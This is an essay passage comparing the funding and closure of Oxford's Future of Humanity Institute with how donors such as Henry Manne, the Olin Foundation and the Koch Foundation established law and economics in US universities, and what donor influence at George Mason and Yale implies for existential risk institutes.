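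When GovAI relaunched, it accepted no money from private companies and published a conflict-of-interest policy. But when a reader asked for more information about a donor named in its 2021 review, GovAI removed the name because the donor preferred to remain anonymous. It said only that the donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry. The public had to trust GovAI's judgement, whereas Oxford would have reviewed any sizeable gift itself. A board with more members from outside the field could provide some of that scrutiny without a university.

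FHI's staff were reluctant to give up their association with Oxford, but most of them lost it when the institute closed. Bostrom then listed himself as principal researcher at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, Stuart Armstrong co-founded an AI safety company, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Bostrom now wishes he had ended the arrangement with Oxford in 2019 or 2020. FHI would then have left with around 40 staff and a willing funder, whereas by 2024 only a handful of staff remained.

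## What happened when donors built other fields in universities

FHI lasted 19 years, and most of the institutes that resemble it are younger, so their records are too short to show whether donors can establish a field in universities permanently. Law and economics in the United States has a longer record. Its scholars use economics to predict a law's effects and judge whether they are worth the cost. In accident law, for example, they ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

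Henry Manne, a law professor who did much of the organising, recalled that most American law schools treated economics as a joke in the 1960s. By 1993 every major law school had at least a basic course in the subject, according to his history of George Mason University's law school (Manne, 1993).

### Manne's search for a host

In law and economics, the ideas came before most of the donors' money. In 1947 the economist Aaron Director joined the University of Chicago's law school. The economics department would not take him without a doctorate, but the law school had a vacancy because its previous economist had died. Director read judgments in monopoly cases and found that the judges' economics was often wrong. His colleagues soon applied his methods to company law, tax and accidents.

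Manne studied at Chicago in those years and then taught law elsewhere. In 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law schools and economists to form a joint committee. *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* (Gindis and Medema, 2025) describes the committee's only project, a study of liability for defective products. Two economists and two law professors debated the study at Stanford in 1969, and only one from each discipline was enthusiastic. The committee had no money for a second meeting, neither association cared much about it, and it lapsed in 1975. Gindis and Medema think Manne learned from this that he needed an organisation he could control, with regular funding.

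Manne had moved to the University of Rochester in 1968, while the committee was still running. Rochester wanted him to plan a new law school but never raised enough money to open it. In 1971 he started a summer course there, where well-known economists taught 25 law professors for three and a half weeks. The course was a success, and in 1974 he founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. The centre moved to Emory University in 1980 and to George Mason in 1986, when Manne became dean of George Mason's law school. It still runs courses there.

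The centre survived two moves partly because it needed little from its host. It mostly ran short courses and conferences, and the professors it trained already had jobs at other law schools. Almost 600 of them had taken the summer course by 1993, and they would have kept teaching if the centre had closed. By contrast, a new host for FHI would have had to employ its researchers.

At George Mason, Manne also gained more power over his host university than any existential risk institute has had. In the SEC Historical Society's *Interview with Henry Manne* (2012), he said the university's president gave him enough money to buy out many of the law school's professors and dismiss those without tenure. He got rid of 14 people in one year and hired 11, without holding a faculty meeting. About ten professors stayed, and the school paid for two of them to study economics.

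George Mason had unusual reasons to agree to this. It was a young university whose president wanted it to gain a reputation quickly, and Manne considered the law school he took over very bad. Oxford, which already had a reputation when Bostrom arrived, had no comparable reason to let a newcomer rebuild a department.

### How the Olin Foundation spent its money

The John M. Olin Foundation, set up by a conservative businessman, gave Manne's Miami centre $100,000 in 1974. According to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*, it later endowed centres at Chicago, Harvard, Stanford, Virginia, Michigan, Columbia, Cornell and Yale, among others. It also paid for people with graduate degrees in economics to train as lawyers. The Roundtable, an association of donors that admires the foundation's work, estimates in *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus* that the foundation gave about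 $50 million for work within law schools and another $20 million for individual research and special programmes.

These sums are modest for a whole field. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* counts more than $68 million between 1977 and 2002, or about $2.7 million a year (roughly $5 million a year in 2018 prices). At its maximum, Open Philanthropy's 2018 award would have given FHI alone nearly $6 million a year.

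Stanford used the money for a programme that began in 1987. It supports research by professors and students, publishes working papers and awards fellowships to students already at the university, according to Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics*. More than 200 scholars have spoken at its seminar. A programme like this probably makes little work for administrators, because most of the people it supports already work or study at the university.

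The political scientist Steven Teles told the foundation's story in *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). According to a summary on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2014), conservative foundations provided the crucial early money, although many of the field's most eminent scholars were liberals. On the blog Crooked Timber (2009), Henry Farrell identifies two strategies in Teles's account. Olin supported programmes at many schools, including non-conservative ones such as Berkeley, while Manne built an explicitly libertarian law school at George Mason.

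Olin's strategy made the field more prestigious but left the donor with less say over its direction. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Teles found two changes that would not have pleased Olin's staff: moderate liberals came to dominate the field, and it became more mathematical and less interesting to non-economists.

The foundation closed in 2005 because its founder had wanted it to spend everything within a generation. In 2008, the economist Robert Litan said in Fortune's *Law and Economics 2.0* that the movement had lost its momentum and its funding. He may have been right about the momentum, but the Stanford programme that the foundation paid for has continued since the foundation closed.

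### Why law schools took to economics

Money alone doesn't explain this success. Gindis and Medema (2026) argue in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* that Manne would have failed if law schools had not already wanted to teach more social science. A rival movement, law and society, offered sociology but never gained a firm place in the law schools. Manne thought sociology could describe legal problems but could not predict what would happen if the law changed. He was not a neutral judge of his competitors, but his explanation fits what the law schools chose.

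Manne also credits three pieces of scholarship. An article by Ronald Coase gave the field a common method, and a textbook by Richard Posner applied economics to almost every part of the law. Because Guido Calabresi taught at Yale, his 1970 book on accidents let law professors who distrusted Chicago see that the approach did not belong to one school.

In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) draws the lesson from Teles that lasting legal change requires a supply of trained people as well as demand. Manne's courses trained some of these people, and from 1976 he also taught federal judges.

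*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) tested whether the judges' course made any difference by comparing judges' decisions before and after they attended, using appeal court opinions and a million criminal sentences. Almost half of all federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. Judges who had taken the course used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher sentences. The organisers admitted judges on a first-come, first-served basis, so they could not pick those most likely to agree with them. Ash and his colleagues can't completely rule out that judges signed up when their views were already changing, but they found little sign of it.

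This is much stronger evidence of influence than anyone has produced for an existential risk institute, and it gives a university good reason to look closely at such a programme. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of the course, which covered the judges' expenses at a beachside hotel. The organisers also invited liberal economists, but George Priest, who often taught on the course, recalled that these economists were kept to uncontroversial topics.

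### Donors on the selection committee

George Mason's openness to private money later caused it trouble. The Charles Koch Foundation, which supports free-market research, has given the university $129 million since 2005, according to Times Higher Education. Faculty and students spent nearly ten years asking to see the terms of the gifts, as one of the professors recounts in AAUP's *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*. In 2018, after a former student made a freedom of information request, the university released ten old agreements.

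Some of them paid for professors at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at the university. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reports that a five-member committee chose each professor and that the donors could name two of the members. The foundation had similar rights over advisory boards, which could recommend dismissing a professor who did not meet the agreed standards.

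The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, had written in 2014 that donors don't get to decide who is hired. He now admitted that the agreements fell short of his standards for academic independence, but pointed out that they had not given donors control. The donors' two nominees couldn't outvote the other three members, but if they wanted the same candidate, they needed only one more vote. A professor who knows that a donor's nominees will review their work may well be careful about what they publish.

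The foundation replied that the agreements were inactive and that newer ones had no such terms. Other documents concerned the law school, which was named after the conservative judge Antonin Scalia in 2016 in connection with gifts of $10 million from the foundation and $20 million from an anonymous donor. In emails to the dean, a representative of the anonymous donor welcomed a new appointment and asked about applicants. The emails don't show that the representative decided anything, but few donors' representatives have such easy access to a dean.

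Cabrera ordered a review of the university's donor agreements. According to AP's *George Mason tightens donor rules after uproar over Koch*, a committee examined hundreds of them and flagged nearly 30, and the university then tightened its rules. The campaign group UnKoch My Campus complained in *A Closer Look at GMU's Review of Gift Agreements* (2018) that the committee had ignored centres such as Mercatus, where the best-known problem had arisen.

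George Mason University did not break with the Charles Koch Foundation. The foundation's *George Mason University Foundation Gift Agreement* (2018) took effect shortly before the old agreements became public and was to support the economics department for seven years.

Troy University, in Alabama, had received more than $1 million from the Koch Foundation since 2010. After the head of Troy's economics department spoke about the work at a conference, the chancellor ordered his removal as head. Times Higher Education reports that Troy has taken nothing from the foundation since the 2014-15 academic year.

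### An unused clause at Yale

In 2006 Nicholas Brady, a former US treasury secretary, and the businessman Charles Johnson gave $17.5 million to endow Yale's Grand Strategy programme, a year-long course in statecraft for about 20 students. Their agreement allowed for a "board of visitors", five outsiders who would advise on which practitioners, such as former officials, to appoint as teachers, but nobody set up the board for 14 years.

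The historian Beverly Gage, who had taken over the programme, broadened it from foreign policy to include domestic politics and social movements. In November 2020 one of her fellow teachers published an article that strongly criticised Donald Trump. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Grand strategy director resigns over donor involvement* reports that Brady objected to the article, began asking how Gage taught the course and eventually invoked the clause. Brady also complained that Gage was not teaching the course the way Henry Kissinger would, which she acknowledged was true.

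Yale said the agreement legally obliged it to create the board. Gage accepted this but wanted members with a wider range of views. In March 2021 Yale announced a board that included Kissinger and other people the donors had suggested, and Gage resigned as director. According to Yale Daily News' *After donor pressure, Beverly Gage resigns as Grand Strategy director*, a senior Yale official denied that the donors had exerted undue influence. He said the donors had strongly wanted Kissinger but had not picked the other members. Gage says Yale accepted Johnson's list.

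When the story became public that autumn, Yale's president, Peter Salovey, apologised to Gage. A year later he announced changes, reported in Yale Daily News' *Salovey promises to clarify donorship protocols*. Yale would add a clause to relevant gift agreements stating that faculty and staff, not donors, make all decisions about how to use a gift. A committee also recommended several ways for staff to complain about a gift, including anonymously. The programme lost its director because of the donors, but they do not seem to have got the course they wanted. It continued under a new director, and Yale Daily News' *'Henry's inner circle'* (2023) found none of Kissinger's writings on that autumn's reading list.

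Gage told the Yale Daily News that programmes with endowments outside the normal departments are especially vulnerable to donors. Yale's history department publicly defended her when the university's leaders had not. FHI's former staff, by contrast, mostly saw their department as an obstacle.

Nothing published suggests that Open Philanthropy had rights like these at Oxford. When FHI asked it to press the university for more autonomy, Open Philanthropy could offer or withhold money, but it had no known committee seat or contract clause to rely on.

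### What existential risk institutes could copy

Because Gage had tenure, she could give up the directorship in protest and remain a professor of history, whereas most of FHI's researchers would have lost their jobs if they had left the institute. Tenured allies can also defend a programme after its director leaves or its grant ends. Manne's summer course created such allies at other universities while requiring little of any one university.

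Teaching a subject gives a department a reason to keep it even if donations stop. At George Mason, every first-year law student took a course in statistics, accounting, finance and economics as they apply to law, so the school would still have needed someone to teach it if a donor had stopped paying. FHI's researchers did not have to teach, so the Faculty could lose them without cancelling a class.

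Law professors could also see how the work was useful in their own subjects, even when they disliked its conclusions. GPI came closest to this kind of recognition in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, by publishing in journals that philosophers respected.

Olin funded programmes at about a dozen universities, so no single dean could end the field. Existential risk research is also based at several universities, and it survived FHI's closure. But Oxford was FHI's only host, and a donor who had divided the 2018 award among several universities would have lost less when Oxford stopped FHI's hiring.

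Making the funding permanent would have meant employing fewer people. If Oxford had invested the whole £13.4 million and spent 4% a year, it would have had about £540,000 annually. Under a funder's 10% limit on overheads, that would pay for about eight researchers indefinitely, rather than rapid growth towards 40 staff. Eight researchers would have been much easier for the Faculty to manage, but a donor who expects the greatest dangers within a few decades has good reason to want more people sooner. An endowment's terms also last as long as its money, as Gage discovered.

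Existential risk institutes can't copy everything that helped law and economics. Economics was already an established discipline, with its own doctorates, journals and professors who could vouch for a candidate, so a law school hiring an economist had a rough idea of the person's training and ability. FHI's researchers came from a mix of fields, and no single discipline's credentials and experts could be used to assess them all.

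Law schools also have students who pay fees and expect to enter a profession. George Mason's received nearly 4,000 applications in one year in the early 1990s, and Manne could tell applicants that economics would make them better lawyers. GovAI's fellowships attract thousands of applicants too, but donors pay for the places, and GovAI would have no tuition fees to replace that money if the donors stopped giving.
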